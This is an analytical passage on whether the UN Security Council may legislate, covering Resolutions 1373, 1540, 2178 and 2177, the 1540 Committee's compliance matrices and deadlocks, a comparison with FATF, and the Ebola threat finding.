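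Talmon also argues that if the Council can make states freeze the funds of everyone involved in one terrorist act, it must be able to make them freeze the funds of everyone who commits such acts, because a general duty is only an individual one generalised. This is his weakest argument, because a judge who may imprison one burglar has no power to write the law on burglary, and most legal systems deliberately separate the two powers.

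His answer on consent is better. Under Article 25, states have already consented to the Council's binding decisions. But they agreed to carry out those decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". If legislation is outside the Council's powers (*ultra vires*), Article 25 arguably does not cover it, so citing the article assumes the point in dispute. Ahlström reports that some lawyers reject this reading because it would let each government judge for itself which decisions to obey.

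Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, takes a position between the two camps. He denies that the Council has acquired legislative powers and does not regard the resolutions as a direct source of international law, but he still considers them binding. He describes them as *détournement de pouvoir*, a French administrative law term for using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. On his view, as on Talmon's, a government deciding whether to pass a law has to comply with the resolutions.

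Ahlström considers actual implementation the main sign that states have accepted a resolution of doubtful legality. At a Council debate in January 2002, thirty-seven states spoke about carrying out Resolution 1373, and none objected that the Council had legislated. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the new Counter-Terrorism Committee, said he was surprised at how receptive they were. The Council has also repeatedly renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate.

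This evidence counts, but it is weaker than it looks. Few governments wanted to argue about the Charter four months after the attacks, and a state could send in a report without changing its laws. By the end of June 2004, seventy-one states had missed deadlines set by the Counter-Terrorism Committee. In Talmon's judgement, many states that said they had carried out Resolution 1373 had done nothing, because they assumed that older laws on money laundering or on aiding a crime were enough. The defenders have the better case on the text of the Charter, because no clause forbids general measures. States have also not treated either resolution as void.

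### Conditions the defenders set

Nearly all defenders of Council legislation accept that it has limits. Talmon requires a "genuine link" between the duties imposed and international peace. In his view, the Council may regulate payments connected with terrorism but not banking in general, and it could not set the width of every country's territorial sea, even though one country's excessive claim might threaten the peace. He also considers Council legislation an emergency measure, acceptable only where treaties and custom cannot deal with the problem. According to Musmeci, Daniel Joyner, a scholar of non-proliferation law who is more doubtful about the practice, accepts general resolutions only as an exceptional response to urgent threats.

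Talmon rejects the view, common among governments in 2004, that duties the Council imposes in an emergency should lapse once states have negotiated a treaty. He also accepts that the Council may legislate where some law already exists. The financing convention covered much of what Resolution 1373 requires, but the resolution was needed because so few states had joined the convention.

Talmon is stricter on procedure than the Charter's text. Article 31 lets a state outside the Council take part in a discussion when the Council considers that state's interests specially affected. Talmon argues that general law affects every state, so the Council must hear any state that wants to speak. *Legislator of Last Resort* (Opinio Juris, 2007) adds that the field for such legislation should be carefully delimited and that the rules should respect states' formal equality.

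| Condition | Proposed by | Did Resolution 1540 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine link to international peace | Talmon | Yes |
| Urgency | Talmon; Joyner | Disputed: most speakers saw an urgent danger, but negotiations took seven months |
| Treaties and custom inadequate | Talmon | Largely: the gap was wide for nuclear weapons, narrower for chemical ones |
| Proportionality | Talmon | Arguable: states chose their own means, but poor states faced high costs |
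| Other states heard before the vote | Talmon | Yes, but late: 36 states from outside the Council spoke, after the permanent members had settled most of the text |
| Delimited field | Opinio Juris | Partly: three kinds of weapon, but a loose definition of "related materials" |
| Formal equality | Opinio Juris | Yes on paper, with state arsenals left alone |
| Support of the wider membership | Talmon | Partly: a unanimous vote, with open complaints about the method |

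Respect for existing treaties is also a condition, though its legal status is less clear. During the dispute over the International Criminal Court, many states argued that the Council cannot amend treaties. Talmon disagrees, citing Article 103. Resolution 1540 met the condition through paragraph 5, though Talmon thinks the Charter did not require that paragraph.

Article 26 of the Charter raises a further problem for rules on weapons. It has the Council draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to UN members, who are free to reject them. Talmon infers that the Council cannot ban a type of weapon for all states or cap their military budgets, although it could disarm Iraq in 1991 because of Iraq's own conduct. Others, including the former UN lawyer Paul Szasz, think the Council's powers go further. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids the problem because it concerns private access to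 weapons and does not limit what states themselves may own. Including a binding duty to disarm, as some critics wanted, would have weakened the resolution's legal basis.

These conditions restrain the Council very little in court. Talmon concedes that the Council judges the proportionality of its own measures and that only a manifestly disproportionate law would breach the Charter. The conditions also have less political effect than the table might suggest. The United States opened talks on Resolution 1373 with the other permanent members on 26 September 2001 and circulated a draft to the full Council on the 27th. The Council adopted it the next day in a five-minute meeting at which no member spoke about it. Resolution 1373 completely failed the consultation test, and several states later complained about the lack of consultation. Yet it met less resistance than Resolution 1540, on which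 the Council consulted far more. The shock of the 11 September attacks probably mattered more to governments than the procedure did.

### Foreign fighters

In September 2014, ten years after Resolution 1540, the Council again imposed general duties on all states. With President Barack Obama representing the United States, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2178 on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. The immediate cause was the flow of recruits to the Islamic State and similar groups in Syria and Iraq. Every state must nonetheless prevent the recruitment and transport of such fighters, make it a serious crime for its nationals to travel or try to travel for terrorist purposes, and punish those who pay for or organise the journeys. It must also refuse entry or transit to anyone it has credible grounds to believe is travelling for those purposes.

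Resolution 2178 contains decisions that bind all states indefinitely, so it counts as Council legislation even though it names particular groups. In Resolution 2396 (2017), the Council went further and required states to collect airline passenger data and biometric records.

Musmeci finds that states reacted differently this time, sponsoring the new resolutions in large numbers and describing them as necessary and proportionate. He treats their statements as later practice that helps to interpret Article 41, although he thinks the original resolutions exceeded the Council's powers. But he observes greater acceptance only of general duties in counter-terrorism, where Resolution 1373 had already created the offences, the committee and the habit of reporting. By 2014 nearly every state had also joined the financing convention. This does not show that governments would accept Council legislation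 on a subject where they had no such foundation.

Wide sponsorship also did not prevent criticism of Resolution 2178's results. The researcher Letta Tayler, whose work Wang cites, linked the resolution to rollbacks of human rights in national laws on foreign fighters. The Council had again left "terrorism" undefined, so governments could decide whose travel to punish.

### Why there have been so few

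Wang writes that the Council has largely refrained from legislating in the past decade because it learned from Resolution 1540, and that changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand the practice. The Council adopted Resolution 2396 on counter-terrorism within that decade, so the claim holds better for new subjects.

The Council can order parliaments to act but cannot make them act quickly. Germany, a wealthy state that backed Resolution 1373, needed almost a year to carry out one part of it. Its new offence of supporting a foreign terrorist organisation took effect on 30 August 2002. On 11 April that year, an al-Qaida bomber had attacked a synagogue on the Tunisian island of Djerba, killing twenty-one people, fourteen of them German tourists. Shortly before the attack, the bomber had telephoned a sympathiser in Germany. The sympathiser admitted close ties to al-Qaida, but prosecutors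 could not charge him with supporting it because this was not yet a crime under German law when the attack took place.

Legislative resolutions are also thinly supervised. Talmon compares them to European Union directives, which set a goal and let each country choose the means. At the time, the European Commission had about 24,000 permanent staff to supervise twenty-five member states, while the office that assessed compliance with Resolution 1373 had about twenty experts for 191 states.

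Relations among the permanent members have also worsened. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations*, traces the slowing of the Council's activism to the attacks of 2001, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and a wider breakdown in relations among the five, followed by quarrels over Libya and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. This timeline does not fit the Council's legislation perfectly, since the Council adopted Resolution 1540 a year after the invasion of Iraq and Resolution 2178 six months after Russia annexed Crimea. The five could still agree on terrorism while they fought over other subjects.

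Even that agreement has become harder to reach. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that in September 2026, twenty-five years after the attacks, the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The statement would create no new law, yet members reportedly had tense talks over which groups to name and what to say about new technology.

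## What states have done under Resolution 1540 since 2004

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 member states had sent the Security Council a first report on the steps they had taken under Resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). States have been slower to change their laws. In 2016, for the second of its three comprehensive reviews so far, the 1540 Committee examined every member state's measures and found 48 per cent of the laws and penalties it was looking for (*Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)*, 2016).

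### How the Committee follows a state

A government first describes its laws in a national report. The Committee's Group of Experts, nine people at full strength, checks the report against the resolution and enters the results in a table for that state, called the matrix. By 2016 a matrix had 332 fields for paragraphs 2 and 3 alone, because the experts look separately at nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, at each forbidden activity and required control, and at whether a law exists and whether the state can enforce it. One field might show whether the law bans private possession of biological weapons, and the next whether there is a penalty for it.

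National reports leave many fields of the matrix blank, so the experts also search official sources, such as statutes on government websites and information that states have given to other international bodies. The state can comment on the draft matrix before the Committee approves it and publishes it on its website.

Most of the following steps are voluntary. The Committee encourages each state to name a contact person, and 157 had done so by 2026. It also encourages states to write an action plan setting out their priorities for carrying out the resolution. Committee members and experts may visit a country if its government invites them. In a background paper for the 2016 review, the 1540 Committee (2016) counted 21 such visits since the first in 2011. Some led directly to a national report or an action plan.

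A state that lacks lawyers, trained customs officers or scanners can ask for help, and the Committee tries to find a donor. By 2016, 59 states had asked. The 14 requests since the previous review had drawn 45 positive replies, a number the Committee considered significantly higher than before but still modest. It called matching requests with donors one of its most challenging functions, partly because its experts kept hearing of aid programmes that nobody had officially reported to it.

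Costa Rica is now preparing an action plan. The Organization of American States led a first workshop there in August 2025. At a second workshop in April 2026, funded by Germany, more than forty people from nearly twenty ministries and institutions worked on turning the government's priorities into specific measures for the plan, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

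### No inspectors and no verdicts

Nobody inspects ports or laboratories under Resolution 1540. According to the Stimson Center's case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Group of Experts has no agreed mandate even to approach a government unprompted. The Committee does not publish findings that a state has broken the resolution. An empty field in a matrix means that the experts found no measure, and the Committee draws no legal conclusion from it.

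Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states that fail to pass the laws it requires, and the UN Security Council has never punished a state for this. In Resolution 2325, adopted in December 2016, the Council restated that states must inform it immediately of any violation of Resolution 1540. This leaves it to other governments to accuse a state of a violation. Some Council bodies have had more independence. A panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and published its findings until a Russian veto ended its work in 2024.

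Russia wants the 1540 Committee to stay as it is. In February 2022 it warned against the Committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2022). The 2004 negotiations give this position some support, because a Committee that graded governments would go beyond what Pakistan, for one, believed it was voting for.

### One objection is enough

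The Committee has the same members as the Council but a stricter rule for decisions. Its experts' proposals go through a "no-objection" procedure, so any member, elected or permanent, can block one without casting a public vote. This applies even to proposals as minor as sending an expert to a workshop.

The United States complained in 2022 that the Committee's experts had to seek approval for every action, and that no other subsidiary body of the Council worked under such "self-defeating constraints". According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025), the US delegate told the Council in August 2025 that Russia had kept experts away from events, particularly those with Western sponsors or on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens. He also said that China had prevented agreement on the Committee's 2025 programme of work by spreading false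 claims about how export controls affect trade. China rejected this. Russia said the Committee must keep strictly to its mandate and not take on oversight.

Whoever was to blame, the committee's work was delayed. The 1540 Committee's meeting summaries list no formal meeting between 2 December 2024 and 17 June 2025. The chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, took up the post only on 29 May 2025. In August the committee was still working towards a programme for a period ending in January 2026 (1540 Committee, 2025), and by October its members were discussing the next one.

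That programme, for February 2026 to January 2027, did pass. But at the time of the March 2026 briefing to the Council, the Committee again had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee. The United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. Three of the nine expert posts were also vacant.

### Renewals and the review due in 2027

The duties in Resolution 1540 have no end date, but the Committee's mandate expires unless the Council renews it. The Council extended the initial two-year term in 2006, and in 2008 it added three more years and asked for a comprehensive review. In April 2011, Resolution 1977 extended the mandate by ten years and formalized the Group of Experts. If the Council had not renewed the mandate, states would still have been bound by the resolution, but no body would have tracked what they did.

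The pandemic nearly caused a gap in the Committee's mandate. In August 2020 the Committee postponed work on the review due before the 2021 renewal. The Council then extended the mandate twice for short periods, first to February 2022 and then to November 2022. On 30 November 2022 it adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the mandate to the end of November 2032. Disputes over the experts' independence had not stopped any of these renewals, presumably because each side preferred a constrained Committee to none.

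At the consultations for the 2022 review, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged the Committee to focus on emerging technologies, which she said could make it easier for non-state actors to obtain the materials and manufacturing techniques for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In August 2025, South Korea told the Council that the Committee should consider whether its matrix template, last revised in 2017, still suited current technology.

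The Committee also sends the Council a shorter review every year, and submitted the one for 2024 on 30 December 2024. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. In December 2025 the Committee adopted a paper on how to conduct it. The Committee has also started updating the matrices and invited states to send new information for them by the end of May 2026. In March the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026) called the comprehensive review a chance to direct support to the states that need it most.

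### What the matrices contain

States had an average of 93 recorded measures in 2008, the year before the first comprehensive review. The average rose to 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016, out of a possible total of about 330 in both years. The Committee called the increase from 2011 to 2016 7 per cent, meaning percentage points of the possible total; the average number of measures rose by almost a fifth. In 2016, 17 states had more than 300 measures and 110 had 150 or fewer.

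Of the 430 reports that states had sent by April 2016, 331 dated from 2004 to 2008. The number of states that had sent at least one report rose from 168 in 2011 to 176 in 2016, and Mozambique became the 185th in March 2022. Four years later the total was unchanged, and eight states had still not reported, more than twenty-one years after the deadline.

The first figure in each cell below is the number of states with a law in 2016, and the second is the number with an enforcement measure such as a penalty.

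| Requirement | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manufacture by non-state actors | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Ban on possession | 135 / 122 | 151 / 141 | 116 / 103 |
| Ban on financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Accounting for materials in production | 179 / 108 | 104 / 101 | 52 / 47 |
| Physical protection of materials | 94 / 83 | 55 / 52 | 50 / 44 |

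Most states had banned the weapons, but far fewer had rules for securing and tracking the materials. The gap was widest for biology, where only about a quarter of states had a law requiring producers to account for dangerous materials. For nuclear materials, 179 states had such a law, mainly because they had signed safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only 108 could enforce it. The biological convention has no comparable agency and imposes fewer binding security rules, and the Committee warned readers to consider this when comparing the three fields.

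The figures for exports are better than those for storage. In 2016, 137 states had export control laws for nuclear-related materials, 130 for chemical materials and 103 for biological materials. But at most 41 controlled the transport services that smugglers might use.

Despite these large gaps, defenders of the resolution can point to a great deal of new law. The number of states that banned non-state actors from making nuclear weapons rose from 115 in 2011 to 146 in 2016. The number that banned helping with such a project rose from 67 in 2008 to 148 in 2016. Over the same eight years, the number with at least one measure to enforce their chemical weapons prohibitions rose from 96 to 161. Nearly all states now have some border controls that cover weapons-related materials.

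Some of this might have happened anyway under the weapons treaties and the counter-terrorism conventions, but two of the Committee's figures help to separate the resolution's effect from theirs. Resolution 1540 requires states to ban the transport of chemical weapons, which the chemical convention does not, and the number of states with such a ban rose from 50 to 106 in five years. The resolution also covers the means of delivering nuclear weapons, which neither the nuclear treaties nor the counter-terrorism conventions do, but there the number of states rose only from 40 to 41. Governments therefore sometimes passed laws that only the Council had asked for, but they didn't do so reliably.

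### Why a matrix is hard to read

A fuller matrix does not always mean a state has done more. Suppose the invented port state whose customs officers had to deal with a container of valves had 120 measures listed in its matrix in 2010 and 144 in 2016.

In between, the state passed one export control act, which filled 12 fields. Another 20 came from a 2005 customs ordinance that an expert found on the finance ministry's website only in 2014. The experts also removed 8 entries for biological materials because they now read an old public health law more strictly. An outsider would see a gain of 24 measures, twice the 12 the state had enacted in those years.

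Some measures recorded as new in the 2016 review came from laws older than the previous matrices, the Committee's tables of each state's measures, and other entries disappeared. The number of states on record as having laws to account for biological materials in production fell from at least 62 to 52. The Committee attributed the drop in biological measures to a more rigorous interpretation of existing laws. It described a matrix as a good indication of a state's record at a particular date, based on the information then available.

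The interpretation matters because many governments rely on terrorism statutes, which usually require terrorist intent and so cover less than paragraph 2 does.

Even a complete matrix would not show whether a state enforces its laws. The enforcement fields record that a state could punish an offender, but not whether police have investigated anyone or customs officers have opened a container, so the port state could fill in every field about trans-shipment and still let the valves through every week.

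Judging the resolution by attacks is no easier. There has been no terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon since 2004, but nuclear weapons are also extremely hard to make and steal, and intelligence services have been looking for plots the whole time. Nobody knows how many attempts the new laws discouraged. Chemical weapons, however, have been used. The Committee's own background paper mentioned the use of improvised ones in the Middle East, at a time when governments there had lost large areas to the Islamic State and their laws had little force in those areas.

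### Why so many fields are empty

Poor countries have the emptiest matrices. These are the percentages of possible measures that the Committee recorded in 2016, by UN regional group:

| Region | All measures | Bans on the weapons | Accounting and security | Border and export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28 | 48 | 27 | 18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39 | 74 | 37 | 26 |
| Asia-Pacific | 41 | 61 | 33 | 36 |
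| Eastern Europe | 80 | 89 | 68 | 82 |
| Western Europe and others | 85 | 89 | 72 | 90 |

A parliament can ban a weapon with one statute, whereas export controls need licensing officers, lists and trained inspectors. African states had 48 per cent of the possible bans in place but only 18 per cent of the border and export measures. In the western group the two figures were almost the same. This pattern fits a lack of capacity better than indifference to the subject. If indifference were the main problem, African states would be expected to have neglected the bans about as much as the border and export measures.

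Gains in Africa also support this explanation. African states added 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2016, more than the world average, while the Committee was working closely with the African Union. However, the Committee said only that the increase "corresponded" with its work there, and states that began with few measures had the most room to improve.

Governments also put their effort where they see a danger, so capacity alone does not explain what states have done. In 2016, one regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities and another had 4. The less a group used nuclear energy, the fewer controls on nuclear materials its members had. A country without a reactor could reasonably leave such controls for later. The Committee has considered taking these differences into account when it reviews states, though it insists that the obligations are the same for all.

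The argument is weaker for countries that handle other countries' cargo. Southeast Asia has some of the busiest ports in the world, yet UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control legislation by March 2026.

Critics often fault the resolution for leaving the words "appropriate" and "effective" undefined. The Stimson Center points out that the Committee's experts are not allowed to tell a state directly how best to comply, and that the Committee has no systematic way to identify a country's greatest risks. States therefore tend to start with whatever they already care about or can easily get help with. In 2011 the Security Council asked the Committee to consider a technical guide. The first, a voluntary guide on export controls, appeared about fifteen years later.

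Clearer standards would probably improve the laws that states pass, but vague standards are a less convincing explanation for the empty fields. A government can dispute how strict an effective ban on biological weapons must be, but that doesn't explain why it would have no ban at all.

Some of the gaps in the data may also come from the burden of reporting. A small foreign ministry has to report to several treaty bodies and Council committees at once, often on overlapping subjects. By 2016, 63 states had sent the 1540 Committee one report and nothing more. Stimson describes a survey that reached the contact persons of 105 states. Only 34 replied, and many said that they had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role. A gap in the data therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a state lacks the relevant law, since the experts may have missed a statute that nobody told them about.

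Most of the gaps in implementation are older than the recent disputes inside the Committee, though the disputes have been the most visible problem lately. In 2016, nine years before the paralysis of 2025, 138 states had no rules on the physical protection of chemical materials. The paralysis does make such gaps harder to close. If lack of capacity is the largest obstacle, help from the experts matters more than pressure from New York, and one objecting member can keep an expert from travelling to give that help.

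### The Financial Action Task Force

States have had a much stronger reason to act against the financing of weapons proliferation than in other areas. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against such financing, as well as against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its recommendations, unlike the core of Resolution 1540, are not legally binding, but its supervision is far tougher.

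FATF and its regional partner bodies send assessors from other governments to examine a country. The assessors grade its laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice, and FATF or the regional body publishes the result. A country with serious weaknesses gets deadlines for fixing them and may be put on a public "grey list". Foreign banks then tend to check customers from that country more closely, charge them more or stop dealing with them. In the worst cases, FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against the country.

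| | 1540 Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of the rules | Binding on all UN members | Not binding |
| Who examines a state | Experts, mostly from documents | Assessors from other governments, who visit |
| Does anyone grade practice? | No | Yes |
| Published verdict | No | Yes |
| Cost of failure | None laid down | Listing, and more difficult access to foreign banks |

Results under Resolution 1540 are better where the two bodies overlap. The number of states that banned the financing of nuclear weapons activities by non-state actors rose from 66 in 2008 to 158 in 2016, and nearly all of them also had enforcement measures. The number with measures against financing illicit trade in nuclear-related materials rose from 33 in 2011 to 109 in 2016. There is no grey list for states with lax rules on the brokers who arrange such trade, and the number of states with controls on brokers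 fell from 74 to 65 over the same five years.

This suggests, but does not prove, that FATF caused the difference. Resolution 1373 and the convention on terrorist financing also pushed governments in the same direction. The 1540 Committee found that many states tried to follow FATF's recommendations, but most had relied on general laws against terrorist financing or money laundering, and few had passed laws specifically on weapons. Some states told the Committee that they did not know how to make such controls work. FATF's rules on proliferation are also narrower than Resolution 1540, since they mainly cover sanctions on named people and companies linked to North Korea and Iran.

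The 1540 Committee could not easily copy FATF's method. Its members would have to agree to grade one another, and Russia already objects to the Committee having any role in oversight. FATF also relies on nearly every economy needing foreign banks, which can react to a bad grade within days. A country that leaves its pathogen collections unguarded faces no such reaction from its trading partners. About forty FATF members write the standards for some two hundred jurisdictions, and the grey list consists mostly of developing countries, a problem similar to the one critics saw in the Council in 2004.

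## Resolution 2177: Ebola as a threat to peace

On 18 September 2014, in Resolution 2177, the Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It had never said this of a disease before. Unlike Resolution 1540, which ten years earlier had given every state binding duties that many governments have still not fully carried out, Resolution 2177 did not order states to do anything. Troops, money and medical staff still went to the region, but the largest commitments came before the vote, so it is hard to tell how much Resolution 2177 achieved.

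### From the first cases to the vote

Scientists first identified the Ebola virus in 1976, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Earlier outbreaks were far smaller than the one that began in Guinea in late 2013. According to *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin 2014), the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, received official notice of the outbreak only in March 2014. Liberia and Sierra Leone soon reported cases too. In May the outbreak seemed to be under control in Guinea, but new cases appeared there in June.

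The Council then moved from concern to a threat finding in ten weeks:

- On 9 July its members expressed "deep concern" in a press statement.
- On 8 August WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest alert.
- On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. They asked for a coordinated international response, and for support for economies that trade and transport restrictions were damaging.
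- On 15 September the Council postponed planned cuts to its peacekeeping force in Liberia.
- On 17 September Ban informed the Council and the General Assembly that he would set up a UN mission to fight the disease.
- On 18 September the Council adopted Resolution 2177.

At that last meeting, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, said that more than 5,500 people had reportedly caught the virus and more than 2,500 had died, and she called these figures vast underestimates. Cases were doubling every three weeks, and David Nabarro, the UN's Ebola coordinator, estimated that the response had to become twenty times larger to get ahead of the outbreak. These figures come from the United Nations' meeting summary, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

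Recent wars in the region, as well as the scale of the outbreak, help explain why the Security Council, a body responsible for peace, took up a disease. Liberia had fought civil wars between 1989 and 2003, and Sierra Leone between 1991 and 2002. UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia, and a UN peacebuilding mission had left Sierra Leone only in March 2014. Liberia's defence minister, Brownie Samukai, had warned the Council that the outbreak "seriously threatened" his country's national existence. The O'Neill Institute's *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014) cited his warning in arguing for a resolution. Liberia's foreign minister told the Council on 18 September that the country had already been struggling to find work for its young people, some of them former fighters.

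In *Collective Security, 'Threats to the Peace', and the Ebola Outbreak*, Wilson identifies six reasons that governments gave in the Council's debates for treating the outbreak as a security matter: it had many dimensions, damaged economies, harmed people's health and food supply, risked spreading to other countries, was too dangerous for any state to handle alone, and set back peacebuilding after the wars. The first five would fit many disasters in poor countries, but the sixth gave the Council a more specific reason to act, and several members relied on it. France's ambassador called Ebola a threat to peace particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict. In November, Russia's representative warned that the epidemic could reignite dormant conflicts.

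Colombia, which was not on the Council, was the main dissenter. Wilson reports that its representative accepted that Ebola could erode stability in some of the affected countries, but denied that this made the outbreak a threat to peace "in general". The representative wanted the General Assembly to decide which UN body was competent. Wilson adds that the overwhelming majority of governments expressed no such doubt.

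All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution. The US had proposed it, and its ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 states had co-sponsored it, more than any earlier resolution. The Global Observatory, an online journal on international affairs, puts the number at 134. On either count, about two thirds of the UN's members co-sponsored a finding that extended the Council's usual subject matter. Resolution 1540, by contrast, had seven sponsors, and dozens of states had asked to speak about it, many of them to complain.

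### What the Council asked for

The Council determines in the preamble that the outbreak's "unprecedented extent" is a threat to international peace and security. The finding therefore concerns the scale of one outbreak in one region, not the Ebola virus as such or epidemics in general. Just before this finding, the Council says that the outbreak is undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries and may lead to civil unrest, social tensions and a worse security climate.

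Thirteen operative paragraphs follow. The table shows the main requests and the verbs that introduce them.

| Addressed to | Request | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone | Speed up diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education | "encourages" |
| All states | Lift general travel and border restrictions that isolate the affected countries | "calls on" |
| Airlines and shipping companies | Keep up their links with the region | "calls on" |
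| All states | Provide field hospitals, staff, laboratories and airlift | "calls on" |
| All states | Follow WHO's temporary recommendations on Ebola | "urges" |
| The Secretary-General | Help to ensure that UN agencies respond faster | "requests" |
| WHO | Strengthen its technical leadership | "encourages" |
| The Council itself | Keep the matter on its agenda | "decides" |

In Resolution 2177, the Council uses the word "decides" only once, about its own agenda, and names no chapter of the UN Charter. In Resolution 1540, it named Chapter VII and wrote that it "decides that all States shall" pass laws.

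The other evidence that counts under the Namibia test does not make these requests binding. The Council mentioned neither Chapter VII nor Article 25, and most of the roughly 45 speakers mainly announced or requested aid. A government could therefore ignore the Council's appeal and keep its border closed after 18 September without breaching the Charter.

The softer language did let the Council address airlines and shipping companies directly, whereas an order could have reached them only through their governments.

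The Council came closest to making a rule in its clause on WHO's recommendations. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the international spread of disease, WHO's Director-General can issue temporary recommendations after declaring an emergency. These are not binding, though Burci and Quirin explain that states that go further must justify their measures. The Council could have made the recommendations obligatory by writing "decides that all States shall implement" them. Instead it wrote "urges", which gave them political support but did not change their legal force.

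### Was it an Article 39 finding?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Council was acting under Chapter VI, which mostly allows recommendations, or under Chapter VII, which the Council can use once it makes an Article 39 finding. Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014), posted on the day of the vote, places the resolution under Chapter VI, a choice apparently made because of Russian concerns. *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola*, an article in a South African journal, places it under Chapter VII.

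Others take positions in between. Burci and Quirin, both WHO lawyers writing in a personal capacity, think the wording points to Chapter VII, but they add that it appears only in the preamble and that the Council took no enforcement action. Ilja Richard Pavone, in a post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog, reads the resolution as classifying the outbreak under Article 39 and then making only recommendations, which he bases on Article 40. That article lets the Council call on "the parties concerned" to take provisional steps, and it is not obvious who the parties to an epidemic are.

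Wilson treats the finding as an Article 39 determination throughout. He argues that the article requires no armed attack, dispute or military danger, and since the Cold War the Council has used it for humanitarian emergencies and the overthrow of elected governments. The Ebola finding would extend that practice. But Wilson writes as if Article 39's "threat to the peace" and the resolution's "threat to international peace and security" were interchangeable.

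Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, builds her argument on the difference between these phrases. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A "threat to the peace" can lead to sanctions or war, so it should require a more likely and more serious danger than a threat to "international peace and security".
2. The longer phrase belongs to Article 24(1), which gives the Council its primary responsibility for international peace and security.
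3. In its resolutions on HIV/AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19, the Council never called a disease a "threat to the peace".
4. Those resolutions therefore show how the Council understands its general mandate under Article 24, and do not widen Article 39.
5. Article 24 also gives the Council implied powers. The International Court of Justice accepted this in the Namibia opinion, when it held that the specific powers listed in Article 24(2) are not the only ones.
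6. Decisions made under these implied powers can bind states under Article 25, as long as they don't involve the sanctions and force for which Articles 41 and 42 provide.

If Pobjie is right, the Council could make binding decisions about a new kind of danger without finding under Article 39 that it threatens the peace. She suggests that this may be politically easier for members, since an Article 39 finding raises fears of sanctions or invasion.

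The fifth and sixth steps are well supported, because the Court upheld a binding decision made outside Chapter VII. The third is weaker. Pobjie concedes that the Council uses the two phrases inconsistently, and that in resolutions on Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 it used the longer one and then took Chapter VII measures. In Resolution 1540, too, the Council called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security and invoked Chapter VII. The phrase alone therefore cannot show that the Council was avoiding Article 39.

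The verb also favours Wilson's reading. Under Article 39 the Council "shall determine the existence" of a threat, and Resolution 2177 uses "determining", whereas in Resolution 1540 the Council only "affirmed" one. In 2020 the Council chose weaker wording from Chapter VI for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. Resolution 2177 reads most naturally as an Article 39 finding without Chapter VII measures, which the Charter allows because the Council may respond to a threat with recommendations. This reading is not certain, because, as Pobjie points out, drafters sometimes leave the legal basis open on purpose when members disagree about it. That would fit the reported Russian concerns.

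The dispute had no practical effect for Ebola because the Council gave no orders on either reading, but it would matter if the Council wanted to give some. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in domestic affairs, which Pobjie lists among the limits on the Council's powers. The exception for Chapter VII would not cover a binding decision based on Article 24 alone. Governments could therefore object that health rules, or any other internal regulations, are domestic affairs.

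Wilson argues that the Council ordered nothing because sanctions and force work by putting pressure on someone, and nobody was responsible for the epidemic. Burci and Quirin also doubt that enforcement would have had much practical value. This is true of the virus but less true of the governments that had closed their borders, since they were easy to identify and the Council could have ordered them to reopen. Wilson himself thinks the Council might in some circumstances impose travel restrictions to contain a disease, and an order to lift such restrictions would have been no more unusual. The Council more likely ordered nothing because a resolution obliging governments to admit travellers from the affected countries would have attracted far fewer than 130 sponsors.

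In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the Secretary-General had already proposed mandatory measures, with the Council working with WHO to enforce quarantines under Chapter VII. At their 2005 summit, UN members called only for states to carry out the International Health Regulations in full.

### UNMEER

Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) at the meeting on 18 September. It was the first emergency health mission in the UN's history. The Council did not create UNMEER or mention it in Resolution 2177, though the mission is often described as a product of that resolution. Ban had already announced his decision in letters dated the day before the vote, and the General Assembly asked him on 19 September to take the measures needed to carry it out. The mission worked under the Secretary-General's own authority. Burci and Quirin stress that it was neither a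 peacekeeping operation nor a political mission, the two usual forms.

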